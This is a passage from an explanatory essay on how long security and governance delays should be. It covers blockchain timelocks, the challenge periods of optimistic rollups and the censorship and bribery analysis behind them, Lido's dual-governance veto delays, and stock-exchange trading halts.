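This time, GFX Labs, a company active in Compound's votes, proposed within an hour to return to the previous version, according to ForkLog (2022). Everyone then had to wait seven days, almost entirely because of the voting process and the timelock. No money was at immediate risk, and borrowers could still add collateral. But The Defiant's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* warned that some loans might be liquidated as soon as the market reopened if the price of ether had moved against the borrowers in the meantime.

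After the 2021 bug, a forum member called kevt proposed a way for holders to reverse a flawed upgrade. It would have suited the 2022 freeze particularly well. Code that has already run for months is less likely to contain a new error than code written in an emergency, so the cost model supports a shorter delay for restoring it. Some delay is still needed, because an attacker could use a rollback to bring back a bug that a later upgrade had fixed.

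## Optimistic rollups: where seven days came from

An optimistic rollup is a blockchain that carries out transactions outside Ethereum and regularly posts a summary of the results there. Ethereum accepts each summary unless someone proves it wrong within the challenge period, which the largest rollups set at about seven days. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025 (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*). The seven days have a written justification, unlike the two days in Compound's timelock, and part of that justification changed in 2026.

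### Why withdrawals wait

A user who wants to spend 10 ether on a rollup first locks it in a smart contract on Ethereum, called the bridge, and receives 10 ether on the rollup. To get the money back, the user gives up the ether on the rollup and requests the original from the bridge. The bridge cannot check the rollup directly, so it relies on the posted summaries. A thief could post a summary that assigned them everything in the bridge, so the bridge pays out only after the challenge period has ended.

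Anyone who follows the rollup can recompute the results and dispute a false summary with a fraud proof. Repeating the whole computation on Ethereum would cost too much, so Ethereum acts as a referee while the two sides narrow down their disagreement. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, describe the basic method:

1. One side posts a claim about the result, and the other posts a different claim.
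2. Both state what the result was halfway through the computation. If they agree on that, the error lies in the second half. If they disagree, it lies in the first.
3. They keep halving the disputed part until a single step remains.
4. Ethereum carries out that step itself and rejects the claim that got it wrong.

About 40 halvings are enough to find one wrong step among a trillion. The honest side wins as long as it can pay the required deposits and its moves reach Ethereum in time, so one honest person watching the rollup can protect everyone's money.

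### The time to remove Ethereum's validators

L2BEAT, a research group that rates rollups, wrote in early 2025 that the biggest misconception about challenge periods is that the two sides need seven days to play out a dispute (*Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*). A dispute takes about 70 moves, half of them by the honest side. According to a reply to the post, most moves in Optimism's system take under five minutes and the slowest takes under three hours, for a total of less than nine hours.

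The week allows for a much worse problem, censorship by a majority of Ethereum's validators. Validators lock up ether for the right to propose blocks and vote on them, and they decide which transactions enter the ledger. A majority could keep out any transaction by refusing to build on blocks that contain it. They could not steal ether in someone's Ethereum account, because moving it requires the owner's signature. But they could post a false summary of a rollup, block every fraud proof until the challenge period ended, and empty the bridge.

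Honest users would have to respond with a fork, a change to Ethereum that excludes the censoring validators. L2BEAT allows seven days for this:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that a majority is censoring | 1 day |
| Agree on a fork, write the code and activate it | 5 days |
| Play the dispute without censorship | 1 day |

Schwartau's rule requires protection to last longer than detection and reaction combined (P > D + R). Detection takes one day and reaction takes six, so a seven-day period has no margin for delays.

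The seven-day figure is older than this breakdown. Plasma, an earlier method of moving transactions off Ethereum, usually had a seven-day dispute period, according to *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (Donno, 2022). The first design for an optimistic rollup appeared in 2019. Arbitrum credits the figure to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and describes it as the longest an adversary could hold up Ethereum before people intervened. L2BEAT agrees that the delay was originally meant to allow time for this intervention, but knew of no earlier discussion of how the intervention would work, so its timeline is a later argument that seven days is enough.

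The five-day estimate for the fork is the weakest part of that argument. Buterin (2025), in *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*, supports it with Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, which took six days in 2016. But a safe delay has to cover a slow response, and the fastest fork shows only how quickly people can act when things go well. Buterin notes that a minority of validators could remove the censors with a simpler kind of fork, which would save time. However, the attackers would probably try to disrupt the discussion about what to do.

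Another reply to L2BEAT called the seven days "somewhat arbitrary" because the DAO fork took nearly a month. That fork returned money stolen in 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Agreement may have been harder then, because the fork changed who owned the money, whereas excluding censors would not reverse any transaction. But the DAO fork did not have to overcome a hostile majority of block producers. If a month is the right estimate, the challenge period should be about 32 days.

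The community might also decide not to fork at all. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's post doubted that it would fork to save a rollup holding $20 million. If the community would not fork to save a rollup, a week's delay gives that rollup no more protection against a hostile majority than a day's delay.

### Using up the clock in slices

If each of the 70 moves had its own seven-day deadline, a dispute could last more than a year. With one shared deadline, a dishonest player could run out the time by doing nothing. Many rollups therefore give each side a chess clock that runs only during that side's turn, and a side whose clock runs out loses.

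An attacker who can censor transactions can still use up the honest side's clock a little at a time. L2BEAT describes an attacker who delays each of the honest side's 35 moves by about five hours, for a total of 175 hours, more than the 168 in a week. If the attacker also waits five hours before each of its own moves, the attack lasts about two weeks, and Ethereum works normally for half of that time.

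L2BEAT concludes that people would have to detect this pattern within a day too. That may be stricter than necessary, because the honest side's clock stops during the attacker's turns. After 12 days, the honest side would have lost six days and still have one left for the dispute. If the fork takes five days, people would have about a week to notice the attack. But intermittent censorship is harder to recognise, and an attacker could shorten the pauses once people became suspicious.

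The number of moves matters even more when each one can be delayed for a long time. Some rollups run on top of Arbitrum and settle their disputes there, and the company operating Arbitrum's transaction queue could once delay any transaction for 24 hours. With about 60 moves in a dispute, L2BEAT calculated that these rollups would have needed a period of at least 60 days rather than seven.

Detecting censorship faster could shorten the wait. In *Reducing challenge times in rollups* (Felten 2023), Edward Felten, a co-founder of the company behind Arbitrum, proposed a smart contract that would count missing blocks. One version would treat more than 34 missing blocks out of 688 (a little over two hours' worth) as a sign of possible censorship. But L2BEAT reports that an attacker could wait for a favourable run of validators before starting, and that the idea was dropped in 2024 because of another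 weakness.

### What it would cost to bribe the block producers

An attacker can delay a fraud proof without controlling a majority of validators. Every 12 seconds, one validator proposes a new block and chooses which transactions go into it, so the attacker can pay each proposer to leave out the honest side's moves. Berger and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Arbitrum, model this as a bidding game.

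The challenge period contains T blocks, and the defender has to get N moves into them, with at most one move per block. The defender has a budget of D and the attacker has a budget of A. In each block, the defender offers the proposer a tip. The attacker sees the offer and can match it. If the attacker matches it, the attacker pays and the move stays out. Otherwise, the defender pays and the move goes in. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the attacker can guarantee a win if and only if

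D(T − N + 1)/N ≤ A

To see why, suppose the defender offers D/N in every block, which is just enough to pay for N moves. To win, the attacker can let at most N − 1 moves through, so it must pay D/N to block each of the other T − N + 1 attempts.

An attacker with enough money can block every offer of D/N or less and let higher offers through. The defender's budget of D cannot cover N moves at more than D/N each, so the attacker wins.

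For example, suppose the defender has $20 and needs to make two moves within 10 blocks. The defender offers $10 in each block. The attacker can let one move through but has to pay $10 to keep the defender out of each of the other nine blocks, for a total of $90.

Ethereum produces about 50,000 blocks a week, and a dispute on Arbitrum may require 60 moves from the honest side. Berger and colleagues assume that the attacker is willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what a thief could have taken from Arbitrum at the time. That is about $200,000 a block, so the honest side needs about $200,000 a move, or $12 million in total. With L2BEAT's estimate of 35 moves, about $7 million would be enough.

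A longer delay helps here for a different reason than in the cost model. The attacker has to pay for almost every block, while the defender pays only for moves that get into a block, so the delay protects the rollup even if everyone notices the attack at once. Doubling the delay roughly halves the money the defender needs.

The $12 million estimate is pessimistic in some ways. In the model, the attacker always sees the defender's offer first, and every proposer takes the higher bid. In practice, about 2 percent of proposers use standard software that fills a block with the transactions paying the most per unit of computation. To keep a move out of one of those blocks, the attacker would have to fill the whole block, which would cost about 60 times what the defender pays. Accounting for these proposers alone reduces the defender's budget to $5.6 million.

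In other ways, the estimate may be too low. An attacker can start several disputes at once, which forces the defender to make more moves. Another commenter on Buterin's post pointed out that an attacker could bet on a fall in the price of related tokens, and so be willing to spend more than the rollup holds. A defender who wins gets back the deposits but not the tips.

### If one move could stop the clock

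A rollup could wait a short time by default and extend the wait to seven days as soon as someone disputed a summary. The defender would then need to get only one move through during the short period. L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion paper from late 2025, calculates what this would take against a $10 billion attacker. With N = 1, the theorem reduces to D = A/T.

| Initial period | Blocks | Budget the defender needs |
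|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $33 million |
| 24 hours | 7,200 | $1.39 million |
| 7 days | 50,400 | About $200,000 |

On these figures, a one-day wait with an automatic extension protects against bribery better than a seven-day wait in which the defender must make 60 moves. It also spares almost everyone six days of waiting, since disputes are rare.

But an attacker can combine bribery with other methods. A reply to L2BEAT described an attacker who first floods the defender's computer with traffic, then tries to push the fraud proof out of the queue of waiting transactions, and bribes proposers only if that fails. If the first two methods used up 23 hours of a one-day period, the defender would have one hour left and need $33 million instead of $1.39 million.

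### From seven days to five

L2BEAT sorts rollups into three stages, from Stage 0, which a few people or companies fully control, to Stage 2, which code fully controls. According to L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, the only way to force through a false withdrawal from a Stage 1 rollup, bugs aside, should be to compromise at least 75 percent of its security council, a group with emergency powers. Until 2026, the minimum challenge period was seven days for both Stage 1 and Stage 2.

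Buterin proposed a delay of one or two days for Stage 1 rollups. Their users already rely on a council that could steal their money if enough of its members were hacked. He considered such a hack about as extreme as a majority of Ethereum's validators turning hostile, so he saw little sense in making users wait a week to guard only against hostile validators.

The worst precedent Buterin found that didn't involve a hostile majority was a 2016 software failure that split Ethereum in two for about 12 hours. He added eight hours in case a defender was asleep when the fraud happened, which brought the total to 20 hours. A one-day wait would cover that, but it would not give a newcomer enough time to set up the software and check it before risking a deposit of 3,600 ether, or give six of eight council members enough time to agree on how to handle a bug. He therefore suggested letting any one council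 member extend the wait to at least seven days.

L2BEAT chose a more cautious figure in its *Stage 1 update*, which reduced the minimum for Stage 1 to five days. The index page of its *Methodology & Framework* forum dates the announcement to 30 April 2026. The five days consist of one day to defeat bribery and four to recover from a network failure. Those four days are eight times Buterin's 12-hour precedent.

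L2BEAT chose eight as a safety margin and does not derive it from an estimate of how long a worse failure might last. The margin accounts for 84 of the 120 hours in the new minimum. A margin of two would have given a total of two days, within Buterin's range. The case for a large margin is that a single failure in 2016 is weak evidence of what a deliberate attack could do.

The estimate of one day for bribery assumes an attacker with $100 billion. The defender would then need a tip of about $14 million to get a single transaction through. By Theorem 1, getting 60 moves through in the same day would take about $840 million, so the estimate works best for a rollup that extends the wait after the first move.

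Stage 2 kept the seven-day minimum because its rollups are supposed to be as safe as Ethereum itself. Ether in an Ethereum account survives an attack by a majority of validators, so ether on a Stage 2 rollup should too. Surviving such an attack requires enough time for a fork.

One critic of Buterin's proposal warned that the difference would discourage rollups from moving to Stage 2, since their users would have to wait longer. Buterin expects Stage 2 rollups to avoid the longer wait by combining three proof systems. Two fast systems would normally agree and release the money almost immediately. The seven-day system would decide only if one of the fast systems failed.

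### How Arbitrum lost 15 hours

Arbitrum's challenge period had already fallen below seven days by accident. The period is set at 45,818 Ethereum blocks, which is almost exactly a week at 13.2 seconds a block. In September 2022, Ethereum changed how it chooses block producers, and the time between blocks fell to 12 seconds. The same number of blocks now lasts six days, eight hours and 44 minutes.

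L2BEAT attributes the error to assuming 13-second blocks. Arbitrum had planned to correct it in a later upgrade, but the upgrade did not include the fix. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* still describes 45,818 blocks as "approximately one week", although its glossary gives the correct figure of 6.4 days.

If a majority of validators attacked, and detection and the fork took the expected six days, the missing 15 hours and 16 minutes would leave the honest side less than nine hours for the dispute instead of 24. Based on the timings for Optimism's system, the honest side's own moves could take almost six hours. L2BEAT let Arbitrum keep its Stage 1 rating while considering a lower minimum for everyone. The five-day rule then made Arbitrum's period acceptable.

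A period measured in blocks can change without a vote or an announcement. If Ethereum halved its block interval to six seconds, 45,818 blocks would last just over three days.

### What rollups have done since

Besides Arbitrum, L2BEAT's announcement named four Stage 1 rollups that could use the new minimum: Base, Ink, Unichain and OP Mainnet (Optimism's main rollup). Base cut its usual wait from seven days to five in late June 2026. It had scheduled the change for 25 June, but The Block's *Base delays Beryl hard fork over B20 registry timing issue* reported that it was postponed.

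Base no longer relies on the reasoning behind the original seven days. Since May 2026, its bridge has accepted a summary only with a positive proof. The proof usually comes from secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that repeats the computation and signs the result. According to Base's announcement, the remaining delay allows time to detect and disable a faulty prover before money leaves. Base calls five days a starting point and expects to shorten the wait as its monitoring improves, but it does not explain why it started with five, which is also L2BEAT's minimum.

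Anyone can dispute a false result from the hardware, but the dispute still has to reach Ethereum. A majority of validators could block it, but to get a false result accepted, they would also have to make the hardware sign it. The hardware is therefore a second safeguard that makes a shorter wait easier to justify, though Base does not estimate how likely it is to fail.

Arbitrum's documentation still gave 6.4 days in mid-2026. OP Mainnet plans to replace fraud proofs with a faster system, but software released for it on 3 December 2026 did not change how withdrawals work, according to Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026).

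### What people pay to skip the wait

Most users avoid the week-long wait by going through a liquidity provider, a business that pays them on Ethereum at once for a fee, takes over their withdrawal and waits for the bridge to pay. This does not weaken the protection, because the bridge still holds the money for the full period. It works only for interchangeable tokens, so the owner of a unique digital collectible may have to wait.

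The fee is usually small. Greg, who works for a company called Sprinter, wrote in the discussion of Buterin's post that providers typically earn between 50 cents and $10 for moving $10,000, mostly towards the lower end. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, tying up $10,000 costs $9.59 for seven days, $6.85 for five days and $1.37 for one day. Providers can charge less because they often get their money back sooner through an exchange or another bridge.

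Fees rise sharply when many people leave a rollup at once. Hart, of the bridge service Across, gave the example of $10 million leaving in one direction. A provider who covered the whole amount might have no money for other business for a week, and would charge 2 percent or more. Hart estimated that a one-day wait would limit the fee to about 0.25 percent and a one-hour wait to about 0.02 percent. On $10,000, these fees would be $200, $25 and $2. The first two equal interest of roughly 100 percent a year, so they reflect a shortage of available money far more than ordinary interest.

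Estimates of the benefit of a shorter wait differ. Buterin expected a wait of one or two days to cut providers' costs by a factor of three to seven. Greg expected fees to fall by only 20 to 30 percent, because providers think in hours and even a day is a long time to lock up money. L2BEAT's much smaller cut, to five days, reduces the interest on $10,000 by less than $3, although it also returns a provider's money two days sooner when demand is high.

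### Validity proofs

A validity proof removes the need for a challenge period because it shows mathematically that the rollup carried out its computation correctly, and Ethereum can check it with little computation before accepting the summary. A validator who censors the proof can delay a withdrawal but cannot make a false one succeed, so users do not need time to organise a fork.

These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Nehab and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving a computation an ordinary laptop could handle would require a supercomputer. Since May 2026, Base has offered one-day withdrawals when both the hardware and a validity proof support a summary, but few people use them because the proof is expensive. In a 2026 plan for OP Mainnet, Optimism said it would adopt validity proofs and eventually aim for instant withdrawals.

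Some delay may remain even then, because the software that produces or checks the proofs could have a bug. Base keeps a one-day wait when both of its systems agree, and plans to shorten it as confidence in the technology grows. Buterin expects combined proof systems to cut withdrawal times to between 10 minutes and an hour.

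## Delays that grow with the stakes or with objections

MakerDAO applies the same delay to almost every change. A project can instead make larger or less reversible actions wait longer, or extend the wait when people object.

### One length or several

Suppose half of all actions risk $1 million and half risk $100 million, and the other figures in the worked example stay the same. The best single delay for all actions is 45 hours, at an expected cost of about $57,000 per action. If the $1 million actions go ahead at once and the $100 million actions wait 53 hours, the expected cost falls to about $37,500 per action.

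This saving depends on classifying each action correctly. A large action misclassified as small goes ahead without delay, at an expected cost of $1 million instead of about $65,000. If more than about 4 percent of large actions are misclassified, the single delay is cheaper. Attackers make this worse because they have the strongest reason to pass off a large action as a small one.

Splitting a payment is the simplest way to get around a delay that grows with the amount. If a $100 million payment has to wait 53 hours but a $10 million payment only 25, a thief can send ten $10 million payments at the same time. The chance that nobody stops the theft in time then rises from about 1 percent to 12 percent.

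Singapore's banks guard against this by adding up a customer's transfers over 24 hours. A thief could still avoid the hold by taking half of the balance one day and half of the remainder the next, leaving the customer with a quarter. But the day between the two transfers gives the customer time to notice the first. Adding up transfers over a week would slow the thief further, but it would also delay more honest customers.

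### Tiers by type of action

The amount of money moved is also a poor measure of the stakes of a software change, which may move no money itself but give someone control of all of it. Several blockchain projects therefore base the delay on the kind of power a proposal uses.

Aave, a lending project that competes with Compound, has used two timelocks since 2020. The short executor waits one day and handles ordinary changes to the lending markets, while the long executor waits seven days and handles changes to the voting system. Proposers can't shorten the delay on a voting change by calling it routine, because the short executor has no power to make it. But the people who divided up the powers may have misjudged which changes are safe to make after one day. For example, an attacker who got a worthless token accepted as collateral, a change that looks routine, could borrow valuable tokens against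 it.

Arbitrum separates ordinary proposals, such as grants from its treasury, from constitutional ones, which can change the rollup's code. An ordinary proposal waits three days after the vote. A constitutional proposal waits eight days on Arbitrum, then passes through the 6.4-day challenge period and waits another three days on Ethereum, for a total of about 17 days. These delays give users who object time to withdraw their money.

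L2BEAT requires a longer exit window the more a rollup's users rely on code rather than people. Its 2023 framework required seven days' notice of an upgrade at Stage 1, unless the security council made the change, and 30 days' notice at Stage 2. The council can make urgent repairs immediately at Stage 1, but at Stage 2 it can do so only for bugs that code on the blockchain can verify, so most repairs there have to wait 30 days.

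### Lido and its two groups of token holders

Lido pools its users' ether and passes it to companies that run Ethereum validators. In return, each user receives stETH, a token that represents the deposit and the rewards it earns. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the program and can approve one that harms stETH holders.

A fixed exit window would not protect the stETH holders well. All validators leave Ethereum through a single queue, so a large withdrawal can take weeks or even months, according to Lido's *Dual Governance: An Overview*. A window long enough for a mass exit would hold up every harmless change too. Lido instead adopted a delay that lengthens when stETH holders object. The system, known as dual governance, started on 4 July 2025 and works as follows:

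1. LDO holders approve a change, which then waits at least three days.
2. Any stETH holder who objects can lock tokens in a special contract. Once the contract holds more than 1 percent of all stETH, no change can go ahead for five to 45 days.
3. LDO holders can cancel the proposal during this time, and the objectors can take their tokens back.
4. If the contract still holds more than 10 percent of all stETH after 45 days, a "rage quit" begins. Changes remain blocked until Lido has turned all the locked tokens into ether, and for another seven days after that.

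A proposal that meets no objection during its three days waits another 24 hours, during which an emergency committee can intervene. Lido had planned three days for this second wait but cut it to one before launch, because the committee was temporary and the time allowed for it to react delayed every proposal.

Lido also uses tiers. Routine payments and limits go through a separate system called Easy Track, which only authorised groups can use. These actions need no vote and go ahead after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5 percent of all LDO tokens object, according to Lido's *Governance Stack*.

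### The formula

The specification by sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), *Dual Governance mechanism design*, increases the wait in a straight line between the two thresholds. With Lido's values, the wait in days is

T = 5 + 40 × (R − 1)/9

where R is the percentage of stETH in the contract, from 1 to 10. An R of 5.5 is exactly halfway, so the wait is 25 days. Each further percentage point adds about 4.4 days.

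Changes can resume only after a final stage of up to three days, so an objection of 5.5 percent can block them for 28 days. This stage gives other holders time to see that the veto is ending and add their own tokens, which can restart the longer wait. Runtime Verification, a company that reviewed the design, proved an upper limit on the length of the whole process. With Lido's values, the limit is 48 days and five hours, provided that no rage quit begins and someone triggers each stage as soon as it is due.

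The cost model would not produce such a large increase. If objections raised the estimated chance that a $10 million action was bad from 1 percent to 50 percent, the best delay would grow only from 25 hours to 72. Lido's wait is instead meant to give enough objectors time to gather and get through a slow queue.

### Testing numbers that already existed

The 2024 specification described its values as proposals "to be modeled and refined". Lido then commissioned two studies that tested these values, but the main ones stayed at three, five and 45 days, with thresholds of 1 and 10 percent.

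Lido's *Dual Governance*, a summary of the studies by the project's analysts, describes how the researchers estimated who could object in time. They sorted wallets holding nearly 80 percent of all stETH by type. People who held tokens in their own wallets could react fairly quickly, while those who kept them at an exchange, with a custodian or in another program would first have to get them out. The researchers assumed that the remaining wallets, with less than about 50 stETH each, would withdraw from Lido instead of objecting.

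CollectifDAO built a simulation in which each holder has "health points" representing their willingness to stay with Lido, which bad decisions, attacks and accumulated dissatisfaction can change. The team simulated ordinary votes, bribery and repeated vetoes, with holders who reacted at different speeds. The team found that a veto threshold below 0.75 percent left many more wallets able to support a coordinated attack, while a threshold above 1.5 percent sharply reduced the objectors' success rate.

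A rage quit threshold of 5 percent made it much cheaper to block Lido repeatedly, without much improving honest holders' chances of reaching the threshold in time. At 12.5 percent, holders became much less likely to reach the threshold if some of them took up to 30 days to react.

The other team, 20squares, used game theory to study what each group would gain from its possible moves. It concluded that game theory alone could not determine the numbers, and used additional analysis to narrow them down.

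| Setting | Lido's choice | 20squares' range | CollectifDAO's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections that extend the wait | 1% | 0.15–1.36% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Objections that lead to a rage quit | 10% | 10–30% | 7.5–12.5% |
| Wait without enough objections | 3 days | 2–7 days | Not given |
| Shortest extended wait | 5 days | 3–7 days | Not given |
| Longest extended wait | 45 days | 30–75 days | Not given |

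Lido's choices fall within every range, but the ranges are wide. With the thresholds at 1 and 10 percent, an objection of 5.5 percent could mean a wait of anywhere from 16.5 to 41 days. The studies show that 25 days is reasonable under their assumptions, but they don't show that it is better than 20 or 35.

Changing one setting alone can also shorten the delay. 20squares recommended a higher rage-quit threshold to make attacks more expensive and give holders more time to gather. But if Lido had raised it to 30 percent and changed nothing else, the wait at 5.5 percent would have fallen from 25 days to 11. The team also suggested a lower veto threshold and a longer minimum wait. Lido's analysts acknowledged that the existing values "might not be perfect" but recommended keeping them for the launch.

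The results of both studies depend heavily on how fast people react. Lido's *LIP-28*, which LDO holders approved in May 2025, states that the good results depend on stETH holders reacting in time. A delay of this kind mainly has to give them enough time to do so, but one of Lido's analysts wrote that there was not yet any data to predict how they would react.

### Objections that come too late or too often

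According to 20squares, the system works mostly as intended against an obviously malicious proposal, but may not when a proposal's consequences are unclear. Holders who can't tell whether a change will hurt them may wait for others to object, and three days is a short time to settle a technical argument. CollectifDAO recommended explaining the effects of proposals more clearly.

Congestion could also delay some objections when protection matters most, because transaction fees rise if thousands of people try to lock tokens at once. Lido's analysts pointed out that a holder who spots a malicious proposal early will probably withdraw in the usual way, which is safer for that person but leaves fewer tokens to reach the 1 percent threshold that would protect everyone.

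The opposite danger is that someone objects repeatedly to obstruct Lido. A participant in the forum discussion *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* warned that competitors could use a low threshold to slow Lido's decisions. Lido held about $33 billion at the time of Runtime Verification's review, so 1 percent was worth about $330 million. But a rich competitor would have to spend far less than that, because the tokens keep earning rewards while locked and their owner can take them back after five hours.

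Lido limits this tactic with a five-hour cooldown after each veto, during which LDO holders can carry out waiting proposals even if more than 1 percent of stETH is still in the contract. Someone with just over 1 percent could therefore block changes for about eight days at a time, but not indefinitely. In Lido's forum discussion *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a user asked whether a single staker could postpone a useful decision. A contributor replied that doing anything significant would be expensive, and that blocking a decision permanently would require more tokens and negotiations with LDO holders.

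Repeated rage quits are harder to sustain because objectors have to wait another 60 days for their ether after changes resume. The next rage quit could begin 45 days after the last one ended, while that ether is still locked, so an attacker would need another 10 percent of all stETH to start it. Each consecutive rage quit adds 15 days to the wait for ether, up to a maximum of 180 days. Honest objectors have to wait too, and at an interest rate of 3 percent, a 60-day wait for $1 million costs them about $4,900.

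CollectifDAO found another weakness in the five-hour lock. An attacker could bribe objectors to take their tokens back just before a proposal went ahead. The team suggested extending the lock from hours towards days, or blocking withdrawals from the contract during at least the last 12 hours. Lido kept the lock at five hours but let LDO holders raise it to as much as 48 days, instead of 24 hours, without replacing the system.

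20squares recommended that dual governance be mainly a last resort, to avoid long periods in which nobody knew whether a change would happen. Lido openly rejected this recommendation. Its analysts replied that LDO holders had already approved negotiation with stETH holders as one of dual governance's aims. The analysts accepted the uncertainty as part of a compromise between negotiation and safety.

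A forum user also calculated that with a withdrawal time of seven days, Lido could lose 64 percent of its deposits within the 45-day maximum, and asked why the designers had chosen these lengths. The contributor replied that the calculation worked differently, but did not provide another one. The contributor added that if so many people wanted to leave, something would already have gone terribly wrong, and that the system existed to let them do so.

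### How one variable delay led to others

Lido already had an emergency committee that could pause withdrawals if someone found a serious bug. The pause had a fixed length, long enough for LDO holders to approve a repair and wait out the old timelock. Once objections could extend the timelock to weeks, the pause might end before the repair took effect. The designers therefore made the pause last longer when dual governance was blocking changes.

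That created a possible deadlock. A rage quit ends only when the objectors' withdrawals are complete, which can't happen during a pause. If a bug caused the pause, the rage quit would also block the repair. Lido had to add another committee to break the deadlock. The committee is made up of three groups from different parts of the Ethereum community, two of which have to agree.

Certora, which also reviewed the design, warns in *The Double-Edged DAO Sword* that a veto adds complexity and gives attackers more places to look for a weakness. Four companies checked the code before the launch, but on 13 July 2025, nine days after the launch, an anonymous researcher reported a serious bug. Nobody exploited it, but during a rage quit anyone could have restarted the final seven-day wait as often as they liked, blocking both changes to Lido and the objectors' access to their ether. According to Lido's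 *DG weakness reported through Immunefi*, the code should have allowed the wait to start only once.

The repair took about two months, mostly for testing. Lido's *Dual Governance Security Upgrade Plan* shows that it also had to go through dual governance. Voting began on 3 September, and the repair took effect around 12 September. Until then, the emergency committee was prepared to take control if objections reached 1 percent. A real protest in those two months would therefore have put the committee in charge before the protest could lead to a rage quit.

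The committee's powers weaken the protection for stETH holders more generally. Any five of its seven members can carry out a blocked proposal in an emergency or switch off dual governance. Three members work on Lido, so they would need at least two of the four outsiders to agree. These powers were due to expire in June 2026, but contributors proposed extending them for another year, partly because AI tools were finding more bugs in code that had passed audits.

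Lido sends funds that friendly hackers rescue from an attack to an account controlled by ordinary LDO votes, because dual governance could delay their return to users. Treasury payments are also exempt from dual governance. When a forum user asked about an urgent change to one of Lido's data sources, the contributor replied that a resilient design should not rely on the main voting process for anything urgent.

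Holders of stETH do not appear to have triggered the veto in its first 17 months. Proposals have passed through the ordinary wait, so the basic mechanism works, but nobody has seen how quickly real objectors would gather. The threat of a veto may have discouraged harmful proposals, or nobody may have intended to make any.

### Size, irreversibility and disagreement

Size is the easiest of the three signals to measure, but also the easiest to game, because a person can split an action, spread it over several accounts or wait for the running total to reset. Adding up related actions makes this harder, but somebody first has to recognise that they are related.

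Irreversibility is a better basis for setting the delay, because the harder an action is to undo, the more a delay can prevent harm that a later correction can't repair. An attacker can still try to reach an irreversible result through steps that each look reversible, such as adding an address to an approved list, raising its withdrawal limit and then taking the money. If the short delay applies to the first two steps, the long delay has to apply to the withdrawal. Separate executors like Aave's prevent mislabelling, but they don't help if someone has misjudged what a power allows its holder to do.

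Disagreement can draw attention to a danger that no one foresaw when setting up the tiers. But someone with enough tokens, such as a competitor, could manufacture it, and bribes could suppress it. Lido's five-hour lock at least prevents anyone from objecting with a flash loan. A veto threshold that is set too low is also hard to correct. An early proposal, *LDO+stETH dual governance*, argued for starting with a very high threshold because LDO holders could always lower it later, while stETH holders might veto any attempt to raise a low one.

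A delay that grows only when people object gives little protection against honest mistakes. Nobody voted against Compound's faulty upgrade of 2021, so a system like Lido's would probably have given it the minimum wait. Even a malicious proposal gets a longer wait only if enough people notice it and lock their tokens before the minimum runs out. Lido's wait goes past three days only if holders of 1 percent of stETH lock their tokens in that time, and some of them may first have to move their tokens out of an exchange.

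## Stock exchange trading halts

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically once prices have moved far enough, whereas Lido's delay lengthens only when enough people object. These halts, also called circuit breakers, last from five seconds to the rest of the day. US exchanges have changed the length of their halts several times since 1988, usually giving a reason.

### What a halt is for

Investors often buy shares with borrowed money. If the shares fall, the broker demands more cash (a margin call) and may sell the shares if the cash does not arrive. These forced sales can push prices down further. *Critical Market Crashes* summarises the usual argument for a halt, that brokers need time to contact their clients and get new instructions or more money. Traders can also use the time to find out why prices are falling, and investors who think shares have become cheap can place orders to buy.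 Trading then restarts with an auction, which matches the waiting orders for each share at a single price.

Halting a whole market is different from stopping one bad order. If a trader types an extra zero, the broker's software can block the order, or the exchange can cancel the trade afterwards. A halt does not undo the trade that set it off, and a general fall may involve no bad order, just far more sellers than buyers. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated mistaken orders in a single stock. A halt and a price limit, which bars trades outside a set range, were about equally good at containing the fall when they used the same range and time window. According to the paper, real prices often fall for other reasons, so the result is weak evidence about halting a whole market.

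In the cost model, F(T) was the chance that someone would stop a bad action within T hours. For a halt, the equivalent is the chance that enough buyers arrive before trading resumes. Trading programs can respond in seconds and a fund manager in minutes, but an investor who has to raise money may need hours.

### One hour and two hours

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23 percent. By the middle of the next day, heavy selling had interrupted trading in many shares, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours circulated that clearing houses, which guarantee trades, had failed. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded in January 1988 that planned halts would be better than waiting for "chaos and system failure" to stop the market.

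That October, the exchanges adopted a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points and a two-hour halt if it fell 400. Brady's argument justifies halting trading, but not the choice of one hour. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues (2011), a panel that advised the US futures and securities regulators, wrote that the lengths partly reflected the time the New York Stock Exchange needed to reopen.

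In July 1996 the exchanges halved the length of both halts, because they and the brokers could by then handle large order imbalances much faster. The thresholds had become a bigger problem, because share prices had risen so much that a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent, compared with 12 percent in 1988. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the market kept rising.

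### The halts of 27 October 1997

The exchanges used the point thresholds only once. At 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, during a financial crisis in Asia, the Dow was down 350 points and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. The second halt was supposed to last an hour, but it was 3:30 p.m. and the market closed at four, so trading ended for the day. The Dow rose 4.7 percent the next day.

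Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, interviewed traders at 12 large brokers and three groups of mutual funds. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) reports that all of them thought the first halt had come too early. The Dow had fallen by only 4.54 percent, which it had done on 11 other days since 1945. No firm needed the time to find cash, few needed it to check their systems, and most simply waited. The staff called the halt "benign but of little utility", though traders at one firm would have liked longer to study the likely reopening prices.

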